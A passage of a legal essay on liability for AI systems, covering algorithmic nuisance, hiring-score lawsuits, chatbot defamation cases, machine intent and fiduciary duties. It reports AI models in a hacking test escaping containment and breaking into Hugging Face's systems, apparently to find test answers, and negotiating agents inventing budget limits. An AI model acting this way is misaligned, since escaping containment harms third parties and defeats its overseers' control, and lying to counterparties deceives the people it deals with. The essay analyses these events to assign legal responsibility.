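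Algorithmic nuisance therefore works better as a reason to pass a statute than as a claim to bring in court today. The statute would also need to give individuals a remedy. Otherwise it would have the weakness Kaminski found in risk regulation, and a rejected applicant could recover nothing.

### Pasquale's fourth law

In *Toward a Fourth Law of Robotics* (2017), Frank Pasquale, a legal scholar known for *The Black Box Society* (2015), responded sympathetically to Balkin's lecture. He compared Balkin's three laws to administrative law, which regulates the regulators, and he wanted researchers to use a wider range of methods to identify algorithmic nuisance. He also thought the laws needed a fourth to be workable: a robot must always indicate the identity of its creator, controller or owner. His subtitle lists the aims as attribution, responsibility and explainability.

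Pasquale kept this law when he wrote his own set. In Brooklyn Law School's interview *Why we must democratize AI to invest in human prosperity* (2021), he lists it fourth, after laws saying that robots and AI should complement professionals and not replace them, should not counterfeit humanity, and should not intensify arms races.

If the fourth law applied to the five employers, each would have to name the supplier of the score when it refused the applicant, and she would see the same name five times. She would know whom to complain about, and a regulator who collected such complaints could begin to measure the joint harm. American credit law already works partly this way. A lender that refuses someone because of a credit report must tell her which agency supplied it, and she can see the report and dispute mistakes.

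An employer could fully explain how it reached a job applicant's score without revealing that four other employers use the same one. Naming the supplier wouldn't make anyone liable either. Pasquale's law would produce much of the evidence that a nuisance claim needs, but a court would still have to decide how much harm is too much and who should pay for it.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

A lawsuit in California resembles the five-employer illustration but involves many more employers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than a hundred jobs with companies that use Workday's hiring software and got none of them. He says one rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers.

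In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but allowed the main claims to proceed. She reasoned that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent because they had allegedly handed its software part of their traditional job of rejecting candidates. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for applicants aged forty and over to join the age claim as a group. The group could be very large, because Workday had told the court that its customers rejected 1.1 billion applications with its software during the relevant period. Workday denies that its software discriminates. At the start of 2026 the lawsuit was still under way, and no court had decided that question.

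Mobley's case rests on discrimination law, not nuisance. His main theory is disparate impact, under which a practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification, regardless of intent. American law therefore already has one way to address the problem of intent that led Balkin to nuisance. Suing the supplier also avoids dividing the blame among a hundred employers.

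But disparate-impact law protects only certain groups. If a shared score is wrong equally often across races, sexes and ages, the woman whom five employers rejected has no disparate-impact claim, even though 3,000 good applicants are in the same position. Balkin's idea would add the most protection for people like her, whom an algorithm keeps out of work because of an unusual CV or an old debt. Discrimination law may also become harder to rely on. In April 2025 President Donald Trump told federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, which leaves more of it to private plaintiffs like Mobley.

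### When the government is the deployer

Balkin's laws apply to governments as well as companies, with good reason. If one bank refuses a borrower, they can try another, but a person who needs public benefits has only one agency to apply to. Governments can also detain and deport people. However, the US Constitution gives people a right to due process from the government, but not from a bank.

A dispute over teachers in Houston shows how a private supplier can obstruct that right. The school district judged its teachers using scores from a company that kept its method secret. In 2017 a federal judge allowed the teachers' due process claim to proceed because they had no meaningful way to check scores that could get them fired. The company could keep its method secret, but the district might have to stop relying on the scores. The district later settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers on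 the basis of scores they could not verify.

Balkin examined this mixture of public and private power on a much larger scale in a lecture at Stanford on 17 September 2026, and he has posted a draft article, announced in Balkinization's *Technology and Constitutional Rot*. By constitutional rot he means a republic's gradual decline, in which government responds less to what the public wants and officials care less about the public good. According to Stanford Law School's *Technology, Power, and ‘Constitutional Rot’* (2026), he attributes it to growing inequality of wealth, political polarisation, loss of trust and policy disasters that make government look incompetent or indifferent. He says technology is making these conditions worse, though it did not create them.

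Balkin argues that the algorithmic society now has a governmental counterpart, the "algorithmic state", which uses prediction and automated decisions in policing, immigration, taxation, public benefits and war. The algorithmic state includes a "National Surveillance State" organised around prediction and prevention, according to the summary in Stanford Law School's *Constitution Day Lecture*. He thinks these changes strengthen the executive branch most. Alexander Hamilton, a framer of the Constitution, valued an executive that could act quickly and secretly, and digital systems help it do both. Congress has kept its formal powers but lacks comparable expertise and equipment. Courts must wait for someone to bring a case, and then must understand a system that may be opaque even to the agency using it.

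LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, has made a related argument that AI expands what presidents can do in emergencies, law enforcement, national security and the control of information. Presidents could also use AI to build their preferences directly into decisions throughout the executive branch, which they could not do through human officials. As with the shared hiring score, a single system can make the same mistake in every case, whereas a thousand officials with some discretion will make different ones.

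The executive doesn't build most of this technology itself. Balkin's examples of its suppliers include Palantir for foreign intelligence, Amazon for cloud computing, and OpenAI and Anthropic for AI. He says such companies now provide "the infrastructure through which government itself operates." They also govern in their own right, by setting rules for their platforms, excluding users and settling disputes. In 2018 Balkin suggested that the largest owners of digital infrastructure might count as "special-purpose sovereigns", and in 2026 he uses the term for platforms. He calls their relationship with the state "mutual co-optation", in which governments want the companies' technology and the companies want contracts, protection and favourable regulation.

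This causes trouble for any scheme that gives public and private deployers different duties. Suppose a benefits agency buys a fraud score and cuts off a family's payments because of it. The agency owes the family due process but may not know how the score works. The supplier knows, but it can say that the agency made the decision. It may also claim constitutional rights against regulation, which no agency could do. Balkin's third law handles this problem better than much of constitutional law does, because the duty not to commit nuisance applies to any deployer, public or private.

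Enforcement is the bigger difficulty. The pollution model needs a state that is independent of the companies it regulates and can measure the harm they cause and charge them for it. In 2018 Balkin still hoped that government, though always a threat to free expression, could serve as "a necessary counterweight" to private control and surveillance. In 2026 he described government as dependent on the companies it would have to restrain. His longer-term hope is for political reform. In *The Cycles of Constitutional Time* (2020) he argued that the first Gilded Age, the period of great fortunes and corruption in the late nineteenth century, gave way to an era of reform, and that the present one could too.

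As a narrower fix in the meantime, a statute could let the family sue both the agency and its supplier and make each liable for the whole decision, so that neither could escape by blaming the other. Courts would still have to wait for cases, but they would get more of them, and the family would not have to rely on the executive to bring a case against itself.

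## AI agents as risky agents without intentions

In 2015 Balkin left open which standard of fault should apply when a robot causes harm that nobody intended. He returned to the question with Ian Ayres, a colleague at Yale Law School, in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). The paper starts from the fact that much of the law on speech, copyright and crime requires mens rea. Today's AI agents don't have intentions in the way people do, so a company might escape liability by giving a person's job to a program.

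In defamation law, for example, an American senator who sues over a false story must prove "actual malice", which means that the writer knew the story was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. If a newspaper columnist invents a bribe, the senator can try to prove what she knew. If a language model invents it and nobody reads the column before publication, his reputation suffers just as much, but there is no one whose knowledge he could prove.

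### Two remedies and three routes

Ayres and Balkin borrow two remedies from existing law. One is to presume that the program intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it did. Balkin had suggested fictions of this kind in 2015, and courts already use something similar for people. If someone acts knowing that the act is substantially certain to injure another person, courts treat her as having wanted the injury.

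The other remedy is to disregard intentions and hold the people behind the program to an objective standard. Where a human would be liable only for acting with purpose, knowledge or recklessness, those who design, maintain or use a program would owe reasonable care. Where humans are held to a higher standard than reasonable care, the same standard would apply for an AI. For example, a company that used a program to manage trust funds would owe its clients the same high standard of care as a human trustee would.

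The aim is to stop anyone from getting a lighter duty by substituting an AI agent for a person. The substitution would sometimes bring a heavier duty. The newspaper would be liable for its columnist's falsehoods about the senator only if the columnist knew they were false or was reckless about their truth, while it would be liable for the program's falsehoods if it had merely been careless. Ayres and Balkin defend this difference by pointing to the reasons for considering a defendant's state of mind. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court required prosecutors to show that a man accused of making online threats had some awareness of how threatening his messages were, because people who fear prosecution may censor themselves. That concern doesn't apply to a program, which has no liberty to protect and won't censor itself out of fear.

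People and companies can be liable for what an AI program does in three ways. First, the program may act on someone's behalf. If a company's purchasing program orders 500 chairs, the company has to pay for them even if no employee saw the order. Second, someone may have trained or supervised the program badly. For designers, Ayres and Balkin compare this to selling a defective product, which courts judge by weighing a design's risks against its usefulness. Third, a company that hosts a program for others to use must make it reasonably safe for ordinary use if a reasonable person would know that it could cause harm.

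Each route needs a person or company as the defendant. Shruti Rajagopalan, in an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), points out that corporations, Hindu idols and other non-human legal persons have always acted through human officeholders whom a court could question or replace. An AI agent sometimes has no identifiable human behind it, and an objective standard is no use if nobody can find a defendant. The hosting route helps a little, since somebody runs the servers.

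### Defamation and copyright

Ayres and Balkin imagine that someone asks a language model to list another person's crimes, and the model invents some, with dates. They think courts should ask whether the model's designers were negligent, rather than compare the model to a careless journalist. Journalists are supposed to investigate before they publish, but a model only predicts text.

Those designers would have to choose training data carefully, test the model, filter harmful output and update the system as problems appeared. They would have to warn people when an answer was especially likely to be false, or especially damaging if false, though a warning wouldn't excuse a careless design. They would also be responsible for foreseeable misuse, because any reasonable designer knows that some people will use the model to smear others.

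Someone who prompts a model and publishes the result has intentions, so ordinary defamation law still applies to her. Ayres and Balkin would treat writing a prompt to get damaging material about a public figure, whether or not it is true, as actual malice. They would also expect people to check a model's output before publishing it, at least until made-up facts are so rare that relying on the output is reasonable.

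Their essay mentions a defamation suit, then pending in Georgia, that Mark Walters, a radio host and gun-rights advocate, had brought against OpenAI. A journalist had been using ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint. According to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025), ChatGPT's output falsely stated that the complaint accused Walters of fraud and embezzlement. Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 without a trial, holding that no reasonable reader in the journalist's position would have taken the statement as fact. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), OpenAI had warned that ChatGPT could be inaccurate, and the journalist admitted that he hadn't believed the statement. Walters was also a public figure and could not prove actual malice, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Escapes Radio Host’s Claim That ChatGPT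 Defamed Him* (2025).

Walters would probably have lost under the essay's approach too, since the only reader did not believe the story. But Ayres and Balkin would have dropped the actual malice test, and they might have questioned what the judge said about negligence. Gibson Dunn, which represented OpenAI, says the judge accepted OpenAI's argument that it had not even been negligent, because it led the industry in reducing such errors and worked hard to warn people about them. A company that leads its industry can still be negligent. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court faulted the owner of two tugboats for not having working radios, even though carrying them was not yet the custom.

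A lawsuit in Minnesota will be a better test. Wolf River Electric, a solar company, sued Google in March 2025 because an AI summary in Google's search results falsely said that the state's attorney general had sued Wolf River. Customers then cancelled contracts, according to Quinn Emanuel, and Wolf River wants more than $100 million. A federal court sent the case back to state court in January 2026. If the state court treats Wolf River as a private plaintiff, it would probably need to prove only negligence, and a judge would have to decide what reasonable care requires of an AI designer.

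In the newest ruling, from July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court allowed Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, to proceed with a defamation suit against Google. Claims Journal (2026) reports that Google's Bard chatbot allegedly spread false accusations of sexual assault about him. Adams called the case "a new frontier for defamation law", but she relied on established rules, which favour the plaintiff at that stage. She did not have to decide how anyone could prove a chatbot's state of mind.

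Ayres and Balkin treat copyright in much the same way. Infringement doesn't require intent, but wilful infringement can cost up to $150,000 per work, and a program can't be wilful. They propose a safe harbour that would let an AI company claim fair use, the American defence for some unlicensed copying, if it had taken reasonable steps such as filtering prompts and output and removing material when copyright owners asked. Courts have not adopted this rule. In June 2025 two federal judges in California found that Anthropic and Meta had made fair use of books in training their models, at least on the evidence before them, and neither required a list of precautions. But the judge in the Anthropic case noted that the company filtered its output, and he refused to excuse the pirated copies in its permanent library. Anthropic later settled for $1.5 billion.

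### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had reduced their safeguards and put them in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the open internet. The models got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently looking for answers to the test. According to *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), they took about 17,000 actions in under two days, with little or no human direction. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that they also downloaded four private code repositories.

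Ayres and Balkin published their essay twenty months before the break-in, so this application of their theory is not their own. The case is easy in one respect, because one company, OpenAI, designed the models, ran the test and was supposed to be supervising it, but nobody meant to break in.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, came close to the essay's rule on substitution when he testified at a Senate hearing. He said that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in accounts of the incident, they would read like an indictment with a confession in it (Johnson 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). But the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, generally requires intentional access. Leonard Bailey, who once led the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not look to the Act as it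 stands. Prosecutors can't easily get around this by charging the company, because corporate criminal liability depends on the wrongful intent of particular employees (Mondaq, *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*).

Cohen and colleagues think a provision on reckless damage might apply, since OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards on models that it was asking to hack. But that provision covers someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and then recklessly causes damage, so the access itself must be intentional. The precedents they cite also involved intentional access. Robert Morris, whose conviction a federal appeals court upheld in 1991, released a program meant to enter other people's computers, though he didn't intend it to do so much damage. Porsche, the defendant in a 2021 case, sent a software update to its customers'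 cars on purpose. OpenAI, by contrast, was trying to keep its models contained.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who also spoke to Johnson, argues that after several such incidents AI companies can no longer say they didn't know what their agents could do. That is a good argument for finding the companies reckless, but it doesn't establish intentional access, because knowing that an agent might break in somewhere is different from being practically certain that it will.

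A court could use the essay's other remedy and presume that the agents intended to enter Hugging Face's systems, then attribute that intention to OpenAI. But the Act's civil and criminal provisions share the same wording, so a judge who read it more broadly to compensate Hugging Face would also broaden it for prosecutors. It would be better for Congress to make that change. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, also suggests that Congress may need to act.

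Under a reasonable-care standard, the question would be whether a careful company would have run this test in this way, so the events of early July are central to the case. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) describes an incident inside OpenAI on 4 July. The company believed it had fixed the problem and resumed training, but two days later the agents were coordinating again in a different way. OpenAI did not realise that its own test was behind the Hugging Face break-in until it contacted Hugging Face about something its investigation had found.

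American courts sometimes describe negligence with a formula from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand. A defendant is negligent if it skips a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

Suppose, with invented figures, that a pause to rebuild the test environment would cost $5 million and prevent a break-in that does $50 million of harm. If the chance of a break-in looked like 2% before 4 July, the expected harm was $1 million, and OpenAI could reasonably carry on. If the incident raised that chance to 20%, the expected harm was $10 million, and resuming without the pause was negligent. The real figures would be hard to establish, but the dispute would be about what OpenAI knew and did, which a court can investigate.

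Reasonable care would probably also have required containment that had survived serious attempts to defeat it, monitoring that could detect an intrusion into another company, and someone with the authority to stop the test. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to document their risk assessments as a defence against claims of recklessness. Under an objective standard, this documentation would help only if the assessments were sound.

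A negligence claim by Hugging Face, however, would face the same obstacle as the rejected job applicant's, because its losses were presumably the cost of investigating and repairing its systems, which is purely economic. The hacking statute covers that kind of loss but requires intent. Congress could close this gap by making deployers liable for break-ins that reasonable care would have prevented.

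Courts may not consider any of this soon, because Hugging Face's chief executive has said he has no plans to sue, according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. The same article describes a new California law, Assembly Bill 316, that stops defendants from escaping liability by blaming the AI, though they can still dispute whether their conduct caused the harm.

Some critics want liability that doesn't depend on how careful a company was. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* proposes strict liability, as for unusually dangerous activities such as blasting. Ayres and Balkin could accept this, since it is also an objective standard. But in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), Calo predicts that courts that consider AI socially useful won't impose strict liability on AI makers under current law. He may be right about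 AI in general, but the case for strict liability is much stronger for a test in which a company reduces its models' safeguards and has the models hack.

### Gervais and Nay on machine intent

In *The Phantom Agent* (2026), Daniel Gervais and Nay accuse Ayres and Balkin of "metaphysical denial", by which they mean concluding that AI can't have intentions because it lacks mental states, and that responsibility must always go back to a human actor. Gervais and Nay argue that legal intent is a tool for allocating responsibility and has never simply described what is in someone's head. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), for example, a Virginia court enforced the sale of a farm because the seller had seemed serious, although he said he had been joking.

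They would sometimes treat an AI's conduct as intentional, depending on how independently it acted, whether it kept pursuing a goal despite obstacles, whether its design invited people to rely on it, how opaque it was, and how risky the setting was. In one of their experiments, AI agents held a hundred negotiations and made up budget limits that were not in their instructions.

Suppose such an agent tells a supplier that its company can pay at most $10,000, when the real limit is $15,000. Fraud normally requires a knowing falsehood, and no employee knew about this one. Gervais and Nay could treat the lie as intentional because the agent devised it independently in pursuit of a goal, and then hold the company responsible. Ayres and Balkin could presume that the agent intended the foreseeable result, which was that the supplier would believe the lie and lower its price. The company would be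 liable under either approach. The charge of denial is unfair because ascribing intentions is one of Ayres and Balkin's two remedies, as Gervais and Nay acknowledge in a footnote.

Ayres and Balkin offer a general presumption, while Gervais and Nay want courts to weigh factors for each legal purpose. Gervais and Nay's approach draws finer distinctions, but opacity and a risky setting are weak evidence of whether an agent acted on purpose. They are reasons to make the company pay either way, and an objective standard does that more directly.

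Gervais and Nay have a better view of criminal law than Ayres and Balkin. They refuse to attribute mens rea to a machine and would punish people who deploy one recklessly, knowing of a serious, unjustifiable risk and ignoring it. They also suggest new offences for creating such risks, which would suit the Hugging Face case better than the hacking statute, although OpenAI could reply that it thought it had fixed the problem. Ayres and Balkin do not work through a criminal example, but they would replace recklessness with reasonableness, and taken literally, that rule could send an engineer to prison for an honest mistake.

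### AI output as speech

An AI company sued over a false answer may argue that the answer is protected speech. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, gives two grounds for this: Americans have a right to receive ideas regardless of their source, and AI companies exercise editorial control when they choose training data and set guardrails. Sunstein (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, argues that restrictions on AI may raise serious constitutional issues when they affect human speakers or audiences.

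Ayres and Balkin reply that programs have no freedom of their own to speak, and that listeners' rights don't give a falsehood extra protection. A newspaper that knowingly defames a senator is still liable even if its readers wanted the story. Lyons (2026), in *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability*, accepts that much AI output is speech but agrees that people can still sue over false and damaging statements.

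That is a good answer to a claim of complete immunity, but it doesn't justify a negligence standard for stories about public figures. The actual malice rule protects readers as well as newspapers, because it lets reporters publish true stories that they might struggle to prove in court. If OpenAI were liable for every careless error about a senator, it might make ChatGPT refuse to discuss senators. The public would then lose accurate answers along with false ones. Ayres and Balkin say that the standard of protection is generally the same whether it rests on speakers' or listeners' rights, which seems a reason to keep actual malice.

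Their comparison to defective products also has a precedent against it. Tone (2026), in *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, recalls two people who relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, ate what they had picked and needed liver transplants. They sued the publisher and lost. The appeals court refused in 1991 to treat the contents of a book as a product, but it distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as tools. A chatbot has something in common with both. The first court to consider whether a language model's output is speech said that it was "not prepared" to decide that it is, and the case settled, according to Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*

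### When an AI's deployer owes loyalty

Ayres and Balkin would hold a company to fiduciary standards when its AI performs a fiduciary's functions. Marks objects in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (April 2026) that they never explain when an AI is performing those functions. The objection is fair. A program that manages pensions obviously qualifies and one that suggests recipes doesn't, but people ask the same chatbot about recipes, debts and chest pains.

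Marks would look at how the deployer markets and designs the system, how the system presents itself in conversation, and how people rely on it. Solove, writing for TeachPrivacy, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have launched features that analyse a person's medical records. Suppose a woman uploads her blood tests to such a service, and it recommends a supplement whose maker pays the deployer for recommendations. The terms of service say that the chatbot does not give medical advice. Under Marks's test, the deployer probably still owes her loyalty, because it invited her to share her records and she relied on personal advice about them. The payment would breach that duty, which boilerplate terms could not waive. The duty covers only what the system took on, so the deployer wouldn't become her doctor.

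Marks also partly answers Khan and Pozen, who objected that Facebook was nothing like a doctor. He agrees that platforms lacked the defined purpose and real delegation that fiduciary law requires, but he thinks AI advisers and agents have both.

*Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a proposal from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, focuses on agents that act for consumers, such as a travel agent program that books an expensive affiliated hotel without mentioning cheaper hotels with better reviews. The proposal would make both developers and deployers fiduciaries within the scope of the task the end user delegates. They would have to disclose commercial ties that could influence the agent, and they could not steer people toward their own partners in ways that materially harm those people's interests. They would also need informed consent to use the data for anything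 beyond the task, and explicit approval before certain high-stakes actions. The steering rule is much clearer than Balkin's ban on acting like a con artist, but the data rule relies on consent, which Balkin distrusts for good reason.

Marks thinks courts can impose fiduciary duties now, by examining the facts of each relationship. Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that courts can, because agency law requires the principal to control the agent directly, and a traveller doesn't control the company behind her booking program. They want Congress to legislate, starting with areas such as health and finance. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would forbid some self-serving conduct by agents, but it was still a discussion draft in August 2026.

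Even a good statute would be hard to enforce through private lawsuits. Someone who overpays by $40 for a hotel room may never find out, and probably wouldn't sue if she did. Genasci Smith and colleagues would therefore require companies to report harmful incidents to the Federal Trade Commission. They also want agents to carry verifiable credentials that show who controls them and what their users have authorised. Pasquale's fourth law would similarly require robots to identify their owners.
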